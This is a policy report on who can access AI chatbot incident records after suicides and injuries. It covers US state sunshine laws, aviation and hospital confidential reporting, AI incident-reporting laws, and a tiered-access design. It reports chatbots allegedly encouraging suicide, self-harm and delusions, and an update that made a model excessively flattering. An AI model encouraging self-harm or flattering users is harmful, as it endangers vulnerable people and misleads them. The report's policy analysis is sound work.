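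A company can usually move an injury lawsuit from a Florida court to a federal one if the claim exceeds $75,000 and no defendant is from Florida. Most AI companies can therefore avoid the Act by moving the case quickly. Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies was in the same federal district as *Ronque*, so the Act would have given her little help against a protective order.

The part of the Act that voids agreements might still apply. The judge in *Ronque* called the whole section procedural, but whether a promise of silence is enforceable looks like a question of contract law, for which federal courts normally use state law. If so, a Florida family that settled a federal case could not be held to a promise to hide a continuing danger. No court seems to have decided this.

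### Bills in Congress and New York

A federal law would close most of that gap. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced a Sunshine in Litigation Act since 1990, but it has never become law. Senator Herb Kohl, its longtime sponsor, explained that anyone seeking a protective order would have to satisfy the judge that the order wouldn't restrict information relevant to public health and safety, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Judicial Secrecy and the Sunshine in Litigation Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the bill in December 2007.

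Federal judges' policy body has opposed the bill, mainly because judges would have to make findings about documents at the start of a case, before they know what the documents contain. The same problem arose in *Schalmo*, and the bill would extend it nationwide. A less burdensome version might leave protective orders as they are now, but never let them stop a lawyer from sending evidence of a danger to a safety agency. That would have dealt with much of what went wrong in the General Motors and Goodyear cases without anyone having to read thousands of documents in advance.

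New York's bill, A7473, copies much of Florida's statute but changes it in ways that matter for AI. The New York State Assembly's *Sunshine in Litigation Act* (2025) defines a public hazard as a condition that has caused injury *or* that creates a risk of future injury unless someone alters it. This definition would cover a retired model that had hurt someone, as well as a new model that had hurt nobody yet, if there was evidence that it might. It also makes the toothpick objection even stronger, because a single past injury is enough.

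The New York bill would also direct the judge to "order release" of information about a hazard, whereas Florida's judges only allow disclosure, so a family that wanted its child's messages kept private would have less control. But the bill expressly excludes privileged information, while Florida's Act leaves open whether such information is covered. This exclusion would give companies another reason to have their lawyers run every review of a death.

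The New York bill's prospects look poor. Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal had already introduced the proposal in 2023, as the New York State Senate's *Sunshine in Litigation Act* (2023) shows. His 2025 version reached a third reading in March but returned to the Rules Committee in June, according to Plural Policy's *Enacts the "sunshine in litigation act" regarding protective orders* (2025). In the Assembly, A7473 returned to the Judiciary Committee on January 7, 2026, and FastDemocracy's *Enacts the "sunshine in litigation act" regarding protective orders* (2025) lists no later action. A new Senate version passed its first committee in May, though, FastDemocracy reports. Bills that haven't passed when the two-year session ends this month will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

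### The case that could test Florida's Act

Florida itself may have the best chance to use its law against an AI company. The state sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a state court in Highlands County on June 1, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The complaint from the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and self-harm, and that Floridians have suffered physical harm. It also refers to the dangers that ChatGPT and the defendants "continue to pose to Floridians". These allegations come close to meeting both parts of the definition of a public hazard, though the state's main claims rest on consumer-protection law.

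OpenAI can't move Florida's suit to federal court on the usual ground that the parties are citizens of different states, because a state isn't legally a citizen of any state. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also has less reason than a grieving family to accept secrecy to speed up the case. *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Uthmeier, announcing the suit, said OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings. If OpenAI asks for a protective order over those warnings, Uthmeier's lawyers could demand that the judge read them before ruling.

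## Does confidential reporting make products safer?

Confidentiality probably leads people to report more mistakes, but the evidence that it makes anything safer is weak. Encouraging such reports is a fair reason to protect some of what a company writes after an incident, but not a good reason to withhold the transcript, which a computer saves whether or not anyone is willing to admit a mistake.

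The argument for confidentiality applies to records that people choose to make. Suppose an engineer at an AI company notices that a chatbot's self-harm filter misses warning signs in long conversations. If she writes a frank memo, her colleagues may fix the filter. But if a user dies before they do, a lawyer can show a jury the memo as proof that the company knew. After seeing that happen, she might mention the next problem only in conversation. A disclosure rule meant to bring out more information could therefore leave both the next plaintiff and the company without a written account of the fault.

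### Do people report more when reports are secret?

The best evidence comes from Danish aviation, where the rules changed twice. In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal what was in the safety reports it received. Christensen (2007), who was a director at the authority, writes in *Learning from Incidents* that the authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, and that accident investigators stopped giving it additional information.

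In 2001, Denmark's parliament voted unanimously to make it illegal for the aviation authority to disclose a report and to stop prosecutors from using one against the person who filed it. Reports about flight operations rose by more than 75% over the next two years, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

The fall in reports is better evidence of confidentiality's effect than the rise. The 2001 law also made it illegal not to report, so nobody can separate the effects of secrecy, compulsion and protection from prosecution. If reports were still at half their 1996 level when the law changed, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only about 88% of that level, so the new system may mostly have reversed the earlier fall.

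Fear of punishment can also discourage people from reporting incidents. In 2000 Dutch police prosecuted three air traffic controllers over a runway incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, and controllers then reported half as many incidents, according to Flight International. A European air traffic official said reporting hadn't fallen in the same way across the continent.

Hospital staff have these worries too. *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting* describes a survey of about 200 people working in cancer care, in which 59% were worried about legal action if they reported an error. But 61% didn't want to get into trouble and 49% feared disciplinary action, and keeping reports from plaintiffs would not protect staff from discipline by their employers. *Clinical incident reporting behaviors and associated factors among health professionals* found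 that staff at an Ethiopian hospital who feared a legal penalty had about two-thirds lower odds of reporting incidents. Staff who had received training had 3.6 times the odds of reporting that untrained staff had.

*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, a comparison of English hospitals, suggests that confidentiality is less important. Hospitals whose staff said that reports stayed confidential reported more, but the correlation was only 0.17, which would explain about 3% of the variation between hospitals. The correlation was somewhat stronger for hospitals that encouraged reporting. Hospitals that reported more did not have significantly lower death rates. That result is hard to interpret, because many reports can mean either that staff are honest or that they make many mistakes.

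Denmark has better evidence of an actual improvement. Its reports showed that leisure pilots kept entering runways when they shouldn't, mainly at one airport with a complicated layout, and the authority ran a safety campaign. It counted 52 such incidents in private aviation in 2003 and nine in 2006. Some pilots may just have stopped reporting them, but the authority was still receiving about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year on average, so the fall was probably real.

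The Danish system covered only events that had not resulted in an accident. The closest AI equivalent is a conversation in which a chatbot encourages a user's suicidal thoughts, but the user then gets help from someone else. Nobody sues over it, and outsiders may never hear of it unless an employee speaks up. In such a case, the public loses little by promising confidentiality and may gain a useful warning. After a death, the family already knows something went wrong and needs the evidence.

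### What would an AI company stop writing down?

An AI company could respond to lawsuits by deleting users' conversations sooner. But it also has good reasons to keep them, since users like to return to old chats and developers use them to train and test models. OpenAI's record supports both sides of this argument, since it kept tens of billions of conversations and allegedly destroyed billions of others.

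Legislators can deal with short retention directly by requiring companies to keep logs. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Courts can also order companies to keep logs, as Judge Wang did in the copyright litigation. But no one can force engineers to write candid memos, so the argument for confidentiality is stronger for internal reviews than for logs.

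Florida's voters created something close to a test of this in 2004. They approved a constitutional amendment giving patients access to any record that a hospital or doctor makes in the course of business about an "adverse medical incident" (quoted in the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 938*, 2005). A year later, *The Unintended Consequences of Florida Medical Liability Legislation* (Barach, 2005) reported that reporting had started to decline, that hospitals were telling doctors and nurses not to document anything that could help someone sue, and that many meetings to review deaths and complications were using fictitious data.

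Barach, a patient-safety specialist in Miami, strongly opposed the amendment. He gave no figures for the decline and described some of his evidence as anecdotal, but his account is plausible. An AI company's lawyer could give its safety team the same instruction.

The lawsuits over cars and drugs are evidence that companies will record damaging results even when plaintiffs can demand them. General Motors, Goodyear and Purdue all did so in the United States. Companies need to understand their products, and that need often outweighs the fear of a lawsuit. But these companies may have counted on protective orders to keep the results from spreading, so their records don't show what companies would write if every document became public.

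Companies are more likely to keep doing reviews but have lawyers commission them to gain legal privilege. That could slow repairs if an engineer has to go through a lawyer before telling another team what went wrong.

### Cockpit recordings

The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1114* bars the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, from publishing any part of a cockpit voice recording. But the NTSB must publish every part of the written transcript that it decides is relevant to the accident, either at its public hearing or, if there isn't one, when it releases most of the other factual reports.

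*Title 49—Transportation § 1154* also limits what people suing over a crash can obtain and use as evidence. They can't get the recording through discovery unless a judge reviews it privately and decides that they need it for a fair trial. If the judge allows it, the judge must issue a protective order, and the recording can go into evidence only under seal. Similar limits cover the unpublished parts of the transcript. The NTSB's report on an accident can't be used as evidence in a damages suit.

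Congress first limited these disclosures in 1982 and rewrote the rules in 1990. Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) traces the law to a 1988 Delta crash. The crew joked about flight attendants' dating habits shortly before takeoff and then crashed because they had not set the wings properly. The release of the audio embarrassed the pilots and the airline.

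NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy defends the ban as protecting privacy, the integrity of investigations, and grieving families. Most of her defense resembles the privacy argument about chats more than the argument that secrecy makes people candid. The recorder runs whether or not pilots want it to, so the recording would exist without the ban, although pilots might choose their words more carefully.

The cockpit rule is attractive for AI because a neutral agency would choose which words the public reads, whereas the two sides chose the excerpts in the Tumbler Ridge and Raine cases. But the rule's limits on discovery would be unfair to a family suing an AI company. Many crash victims' families can do without the recording because they start with a published transcript and an official investigation, but a family whose son died after talking to a chatbot usually has neither.

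The ban on releasing audio is also getting harder to enforce. In May 2026 the NTSB temporarily took down its public files on thousands of investigations because people had reconstructed cockpit audio from a UPS crash that killed 15 people in Kentucky. The agency had published spectrograms, images that show the frequencies in a sound, while trying to identify a ringing noise. John McElhone, who said he knew nothing about audio, used AI tools to turn them back into sound in about ten minutes. People are likely to try to reconstruct the missing parts of partly redacted chat records too.

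### Protecting the analysis but not the chart

Medicine has a rule that fits AI incident records better. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets a hospital send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organization, an outside body that studies errors and advises hospitals. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 299b–21* defines protected material as reports, data and analyses that a hospital prepares for such an organization and sends to it. The definition excludes the patient's medical record, billing information and any other original record, even if the hospital sends the organization a copy.

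Under *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 299b–22*, litigants can't get the analysis in discovery, regulators can't demand it for a civil case, and journalists can't obtain it under freedom of information laws. A judge may allow its use in a criminal case after reviewing it privately and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere. The Act also forbids hospitals from punishing employees who report in good faith.

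Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose of a drug and the patient dies. The family can get the chart, which shows the dose, the time and the patient's heart rate afterward, but not the later analysis in which the hospital's reviewers concluded that two drugs had nearly identical labels. The family's expert could work that out independently, but might never learn that the reviewers had noticed the same problem after two earlier mistakes.

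The health department's inspector general concludes in *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (HHS OIG, 2025) that the Act hasn't done much for patients nationally. About 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered harm in 2008, when patient safety organizations began operating, and 25% did in 2018. Hospitals' own systems failed to record 49% of the harm that inspectors found among the 2018 patients. The government also built a national database to collect the organizations' lessons, but in 2022 only three of the 44 organizations that said they worked with hospitals sent it any data.

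One reason, the inspectors found, is that some hospitals report less or don't take part because they don't trust the privilege to hold up in court. Supporters of confidentiality could fairly argue that the Act has never had a proper test. Taking part seems to help individual hospitals, and nearly all those that do told the same office in 2019 that they found it valuable. But experts at a patient safety group told the inspectors that some hospitals may be sending reports to these organizations to hide mistakes from patients and families. The inspectors did not establish whether this was true.

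Families have hardly any part in the programme. Most of the organizations the inspectors interviewed don't accept reports from patients, even though a patient may notice things the staff missed. An AI version with the same gap would depend on companies to notice their own failures, but a user's mother is often the first person to read the chats and see what went wrong.

### Are safety flags a record or an analysis?

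If courts treated AI companies like hospitals, a family would get the transcript, the metadata and the system instructions in force at the time, but the company could withhold its later review of why the chatbot replied as it did. Safety-classifier flags are harder to categorize because a flag is a judgment about the conversation, like the review, but software produces it automatically during the conversation.

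A flag, like the alarm on a heart monitor, belongs with the original record. The company uses it to run the product, either to block a reply or to alert a reviewer to an account, and would create it even if nobody ever studied an incident. A staff note explaining why an account deserved a ban but not a call to the police also belongs with the original record, because someone made that decision before the harm occurred. But if engineers run the conversation through a newer classifier after a death to see what the old one missed, the new score is analysis.

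Companies would have a reason to obscure this distinction. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS clarifies Patient Safety Quality Improvement Act requirements* reports that some hospitals kept patient records only in the system meant for protected reports, then refused to disclose them. An AI company could similarly store every flag in a "safety review system" and claim that the contents are analysis.

The boundary has already led to litigation. In *In re BayCare Medical Group*, a doctor, Tara Loux, sued her former employers for discrimination. The trial judge ordered them to produce quality files and referral logs, and they asked an appeals court to treat those as privileged. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court held that the federal Act doesn't protect incident reports that state law already requires hospitals to keep. A similar rule would settle most disputes about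 flags, because a company could not withhold a record that it makes to run the product or to comply with a law.

The candour argument does apply to flags in one respect. Giving flags to plaintiffs could discourage companies from using sensitive filters, which produce thousands of flags that a plaintiff can accuse them of ignoring. But a company that chose not to use a filter would have to explain that choice to a jury, especially if its competitors had filters. A company with a filter could also defend itself by showing how often its flags are false alarms. If 99 of every 100 flagged users turn out to be writing crime fiction, one flag is poor evidence that staff should have called the police.

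### What AI incident laws require

None of the main AI incident-reporting laws was written with a single chatbot-related suicide in mind, and the two American ones almost certainly don't cover such a case.

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Would one suicide count? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Almost certainly not |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Almost certainly not |
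| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days, or 10 after a death | Not for an ordinary chatbot |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most powerful general-purpose models) | "Without undue delay" | Possibly |

SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the definition, which includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in one incident. The harm must also come from one of a few listed causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people with guns, so even that attack would fall outside this part of the definition.

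Another part of the statute covers loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. It probably doesn't apply to a chatbot that encourages suicide against its developer's instructions, because the developer could still change or switch off the model at any time. A family's lawyer might argue that it does, since the statute doesn't define "loss of control."

A developer that discovers a critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The rule applies only if the event already meets the definition of a critical safety incident. It does not create a general duty to warn the police about dangerous users, and it would not have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account.

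A report under SB 53 needs to contain only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to attach a transcript. The report is exempt from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist can't use that law to get it. From January 2027 the state must produce an annual summary that anonymises and combines the incidents. The exemption doesn't make the report privileged in a lawsuit, so a plaintiff could still ask the company for its copy in discovery.

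California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, comes closer to covering suicide. From July 2027, companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That count omits conversations in which the chatbot should have made a referral but didn't.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned the act with California's law and gave New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules. The department could ask for more detail than California does, but New York is unlikely to cover incidents that kill only one person if it uses California's definitions.

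The important difference between New York's and California's rules is when the duty to report begins. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that companies in New York must report within 72 hours even if they only reasonably believe an incident has occurred, whereas California's duty begins only when one definitely has. New York's rule stops a company from delaying a report by prolonging its investigation. It also gives employees a reason not to write "I think this was an incident" in an email, since those words could start the 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which give the company a reason to report anyway.

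The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is much broader, because it includes any death that an AI system directly or indirectly led to. But Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure, and not to ordinary chatbots. The EU planned to apply most of its high-risk rules from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

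Article 55 may matter more for chatbots. It requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. A company could dispute whether its model "led" to a suicide, but the word "indirectly" makes that argument harder.

Article 78 requires the authorities that receive these reports to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, including trade secrets and source code. So Europe gives officials a good deal of information and the public much less. The article restricts the officials, but a family can still ask a court for the company's evidence under the new product liability rules.

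Unlike these laws, the early-warning system for cars requires manufacturers to tell the government about individual death claims. No American AI law seems to require that, although a company would almost certainly know about a lawsuit over a death, and counting such lawsuits would not reveal anyone's messages.

### What public bodies can get for themselves

State attorneys general can investigate without waiting for companies to report. Eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and that it assisted or failed to discourage suicide. States can usually demand documents before suing, and once they sue, they have discovery like any other plaintiff. They can also ask about many deaths at once and look for a pattern that a single family can't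 see.

The hospital law's privilege applies to governments bringing civil cases as well as to families, so copying it could prevent Florida from obtaining the internal warnings it accuses OpenAI of suppressing. Legislators could avoid this by keeping internal reviews out of private lawsuits but letting regulators read them. Engineers might then be less candid, since they can fear a regulator more than a family's lawyer, but someone outside the company could check whether the reviews led to repairs.

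Members of Congress have proposed giving the federal government direct access to AI companies. As of December 4, 2026, there were three major proposals on the most powerful AI systems, none of them law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and one, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. If those evaluators had access to incident records, they could read them without waiting for a lawsuit over a death and without making them public.

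Public-records law can make a transcript public even when the company, the user and the investigators would all prefer to keep it private. In Florida, police and prosecutors can withhold information about an active investigation, but evidence they give to a defendant's lawyers generally becomes a public record. A judge can delay its release if publicity would endanger a fair trial, and other exemptions protect some personal details. The same rules apply to any ChatGPT messages that prosecutors hold in the case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people.

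This route depends on whether the police obtained the chats and on the state where the death occurred, not on whether the transcript would make anyone safer. It is least likely to help after a suicide, because if the police have no suspect, they may never ask the company for the conversation.

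## What access rules would suit AI incident records?

Tiered access would probably suit AI incident records best. Different people would receive different parts of a record on fixed dates, most of them without having to sue first. The family's lawyers and a regulator would see nearly everything. Researchers would see the conversation without names, and the public would get a short official notice and, if the family agreed, a redacted transcript. Tiered access takes more work to set up than the alternatives, and judges would still have to settle the hard cases.

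### Four regimes

A state could let the company keep the record private unless a court orders its release, which is roughly how American law treats most chat logs until somebody sues. This costs the state almost nothing and keeps the user's relatives and neighbours out of the news. But after a death, the family has to sue to find out whether it has a case, and other users of the product learn nothing from what happened.

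Under case-by-case balancing, a judge weighs the need for each document against the harm of releasing it. A judge can notice things that no general rule would anticipate. For example, Judge Corley refused to hide the sexual exchanges quoted in the Tumbler Ridge complaints. A fixed rule about minors and sexual content would almost certainly have hidden them. The weakness is that judges mostly rule on what somebody files and disputes, and the other side seldom disputes a sealing request.

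Under presumptive openness, once a product has apparently killed or badly injured someone, the record becomes public unless somebody shows why part of it shouldn't. Florida's statute and New York's bill lean toward this approach for public hazards. This rule would warn people soonest, and it doesn't depend on an active regulator. It is hardest on people who don't know they are in the transcript, since they would have to object to a document they had never heard of.

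| Regime | Can the injured party prove a case? | Can others learn of a continuing danger? | Are bystanders protected? | What does it cost to run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy unless a court orders otherwise | Only by suing, and only if the log still exists | Rarely | Very well | Little for the state, a lot for whoever wants the record |
| Case-by-case balancing | Usually, after a fight | Only from what someone files | Fairly well, if the judge reads closely | A lot in every disputed case |
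| Presumptive openness | Yes, and soon | Yes, in detail | Badly, unless someone redacts names first | A lot at the start of every case |
| Tiered access | Yes, mostly without a fight | Yes, in less detail | Well, though more people hold copies | A lot to set up, less for each case |

Tiered access is the best option mainly because it allows different decisions for different people. Presumptive openness is still better for a company's general safety tests, which contain no private messages.

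### Published proposals

The combination of rules below and most of the deadlines are original to this report, but many of the parts come from existing laws or published proposals.

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draw largely on news articles, so they lack activity logs and system details (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). The Federation of American Scientists considers such databases better suited to public accountability than to government use, and wants Congress to create a federal reporting system. According to PYMNTS, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require high-risk incidents to be reported to the federal government.

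Ezell and his co-authors propose that an incident report include a redacted log and identify the exact version of the model. The developer would keep the complete log and a history of changes to the system, and give them to investigators on request. The proposal was written for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks, but it works for chatbots too.

The history of changes to a model matters because it can help explain the behavior in a transcript. In April 2025 an update made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering, and OpenAI concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. A family reading a transcript from that week would see the flattery but not its cause.

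Other proposals concern who should have access. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the power to halt AI systems, reports that The Future Society, a policy organisation, recommended in 2026 that investigators get a statutory right to incident data. The paper also describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to place independent evaluators inside the leading AI companies with the same access as employees and a right to publish. The EU's scientific panel on general-purpose AI has weaker powers. It can raise concerns but cannot by itself compel a company to give it access.

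### Who would see which part

In the table, the "opposing party" is whoever is suing the company. This may be the user's estate or a stranger the user hurt.

| Part of the record | User or estate | Opposing party | Regulator or coroner | Vetted researcher | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Yes | Yes, under a protective order | Yes | Without names, on a secure system | Redacted, if the estate agrees or a judge orders it |
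| Other people's names | Yes | Lawyers and experts only | Yes | No | No |
| Dangerous instructions | On request | Lawyers and experts only | Yes | Only if the project needs them | No, but a label says what is missing |
| System instructions and history of changes | Model version only | Yes, under a protective order | Yes | Yes, on a secure system | Model version, and any instruction that contributed |
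| Safety flags and scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Totals |
| Staff notes from before the harm | No | Yes | Yes | Without names | The regulator's summary |
| Internal review written afterwards | No | The facts, and more if a judge orders it | Yes | With the regulator's permission | Any repairs |

The estate gets what the user could have seen, plus the flags, because the flags help it decide whether to sue. A user could change this in the account settings while alive. The last two rows treat the original record differently from later analysis, so that engineers have less reason to stop writing candid reviews.

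Access rules are harder to set when the teenager survives. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control* describes the CHATBOT Act, a bill that would require AI companies to let parents monitor a child's conversations. After a serious injury, a parent usually needs the transcript to sue. But a 16-year-old who told a chatbot about abuse by a parent should be able to ask a judge to keep the transcript from that parent.

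The most difficult request comes from someone who fears a living user. In April 2026 a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe asked a court to order the company to cut off one user's access to ChatGPT, warn any other potential victims in his logs, and preserve and produce his complete chats (*Ex Parte Application for TRO*, 2026). Under tiered access, the company would immediately preserve all of his chats. Doe's lawyers would quickly receive the passages about her, and the user could object before they saw the rest. If the passages contained a threat, the company should warn her without waiting for these steps.

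### Saving the record

Britain has come closest to an automatic rule for preserving a dead user's data, although it covers only children. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires a coroner, the official who investigates unexplained deaths, to notify the communications regulator, Ofcom, within five working days of learning of the body of a child aged 5 to 17. The coroner does not have to do this if the death needs no investigation or the child's online activity is clearly irrelevant. Once notified, Ofcom orders online services to keep the child's data for six months, and the coroner can ask Ofcom to extend that period. The coroners' duty had not come into force by late July 2026.

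People call this rule Jools' Law, after Julian Sweeney, who died in 2022 at 14. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Social media user data and inquest practice after Jools’ Law* (2026), a police officer asked TikTok for his data, but TikTok refused to hand it over without a court order, which she couldn't get because she wasn't investigating a sufficiently serious crime. The inquest's final hearing took less than half an hour. Julian's mother, Ellen Roome, spent years campaigning and investigating, and in July 2026 the High Court ordered a new inquest, partly because the first had not looked closely enough at his use of social media.

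An AI rule should cover adults as well, and should not depend on a coroner. The company would have to freeze the record within 24 hours of learning that its product may have contributed to a death or serious injury, whether it learns this from a relative, the police, a lawsuit, a news story or its own staff. Reports from people matter because automatic monitoring misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3% of incidents. The company should also search for the person's other accounts, since Doughty Street Chambers warns that a child may have several on one service.

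Six months is too short for American families. California generally gives them two years to sue over a death, so the freeze should last at least three years.

The company's ordinary retention period still matters, because a family may take months to connect a death with a chatbot. Ezell and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that Anthropic's policy was to keep conversations for 30 days by default and for up to two years if they broke its rules. They suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely. A company could therefore keep conversations for a year if its filters flag them for suicide or violence, even if the user deletes them. It would hold them in a locked store that it may open only after a report of serious harm. This is the least comfortable part of the design, because someone who deletes a conversation about suicide usually has a good reason, and most of the people whose conversations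 are stored would never come to any harm.

### Deadlines, and who has to argue

After the freeze, each audience would have its own date:

- **Regulator or coroner:** 10 days after the company learns of the harm, which matches the EU's deadline for deaths involving high-risk systems.
- **User or estate:** 30 days after asking and proving who they are.
- **Public notice:** 90 days after the company learns of the harm.
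- **Opposing party:** 30 days after discovery begins.

Families also need someone to ask. In draft guidance for online services, Ofcom recommended a simple complaints process with a named team or person and a clear response time. AI companies could do this now without a new law.

Anyone who wants to withhold part of a record from a person entitled to it should have to give a reason for each passage. Bystanders' names are an exception, because the company would remove them from the public version automatically. Someone who wants to publish a transcript against the estate's wishes, however, should have to show a judge that the official notice leaves out something the public needs. An attacker's estate should not be able to block publication this way, since the victims' families have at least as good a claim to decide.

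A log would list every redaction, with its page, the reason for it, who requested it and a label describing what was removed. An expert chosen by the regulator would check a sample of the labels against the original text.

Secrecy should also expire, so that nobody has to go to court over decades-old documents, as plaintiffs did with General Motors. For AI, three years seems long enough to protect most business information, and a company could renew protection for a specific passage by proving that a competitor could still use it. Wording that gets past a safeguard could be released once it no longer works on any widely used model. Weapons instructions and the names of living bystanders would stay secret.

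### Letting lawyers share evidence

No protective order should stop a lawyer from sending evidence of a danger to a safety regulator, which would have to keep it confidential.

Sharing with other plaintiffs needs a little more control. Virginia's approach is a good start, because the second lawyer must agree to obey the first case's protective order. But Virginia makes the first lawyer ask a judge for permission, and plaintiffs' lawyers tend to avoid fights over secrecy. It would be better to allow sharing by default and give the company 14 days to object that the cases aren't similar.

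Some families suing OpenAI may get much of this anyway. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge put 13 California lawsuits over ChatGPT into one coordinated proceeding, where shared discovery is among the issues, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The proceeding includes the Raine and Adams cases. If the Raines' lawyers obtain OpenAI's suicide-safety tests, the other families may not have to request them separately. But the proceeding covers only California state cases, so it excludes the federal lawsuit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate and any lawsuit filed against OpenAI in another state.

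### Researchers, and the European model

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, gives approved researchers access to internal data from the largest platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) sets out how it works:

1. Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, disclose their funding, declare that they have no relevant commercial interest, and promise to publish their results free of charge. They also have to explain why they need the data and how they will protect it.
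2. The regulator has 80 working days to decide, though it can take longer if it gives reasons.
3. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request with a date and conditions. It can require researchers to work on a secure system that keeps a log of everyone's access.
4. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if access would create a serious vulnerability. Commercial concerns may justify stricter conditions, but they aren't an automatic ground for refusal.
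5. If the platform loses, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator can decline to take part.

An AI incident regime should copy the rule that a company doesn't choose which researchers see its records. It should also copy the treatment of commercial concerns, which turns most trade-secret disputes into disputes over security measures, such as passwords and locked rooms.

The procedure is slow, though. The decision and mediation can take up to 145 working days, or about seven months, not counting the platform's request for changes. By May 19, 2026, more than ten months after the Commission adopted the rules, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). At least one project has since begun. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group,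 is using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026).

ChatGPT comes under Article 40 in January 2027, because the Commission classified it as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026. The classification is based on its search function, which 159.1 million people in the EU use. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the ordinary chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this hasn't been settled. The question matters because people who talk to ChatGPT about suicide usually aren't searching the web. Article 40 is also meant for research on risks across the EU, so it doesn't give anyone a right to the transcript from a particular death case.

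Researchers elsewhere have less access to data. A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to obtaining social media data, even for studies of children's safety (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

### An invented case

Suppose a 24-year-old man in Oregon kills himself after eight months of talking to a chatbot. The conversation fills 300 pages. He names other people on 12 of them, mostly a former girlfriend and a colleague, and the chatbot gives him dangerous instructions on four others. The company's classifier scored the conversation 40 times. Nine scores were high enough to alert staff, but nobody opened the alerts. After his death, engineers write a 15-page internal review.

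His sister can't unlock his phone, but she knows he used the chatbot, and she reports his death to the company. Under tiered access, the dates run from her report:

| Day | Who | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody yet | The company freezes the record, including chats he deleted in the past month |
| 10 | Regulator and coroner | All 300 pages, the 40 scores, the system instructions and any staff notes |
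| 60 | His sister, whom a court made executor on day 30 | The 300 pages, with the instructions on four of them covered unless she asks, and the 40 scores |
| 75 | Regulator | The 15-page review |
| 90 | Public | A one-page notice without his name or any quotations |
| 120 | Public, if his sister agrees | 284 complete pages, 12 without names, and four with labelled gaps |
| 240 | His sister's lawyers and experts, if she sues | Everything except the opinions in the review |
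| About 300 | Vetted researchers | The 300 pages without names or instructions, and the scores, on a secure system with many other cases |

The notice on day 90 would state the model version, the kind of harm, the fact that nine alerts went unopened, and any changes the company has made. A parent could act on that without reading what the man wrote. Preparing the redacted transcript would take about ten hours of reading at two minutes a page, plus an expert's time on the four dangerous pages.

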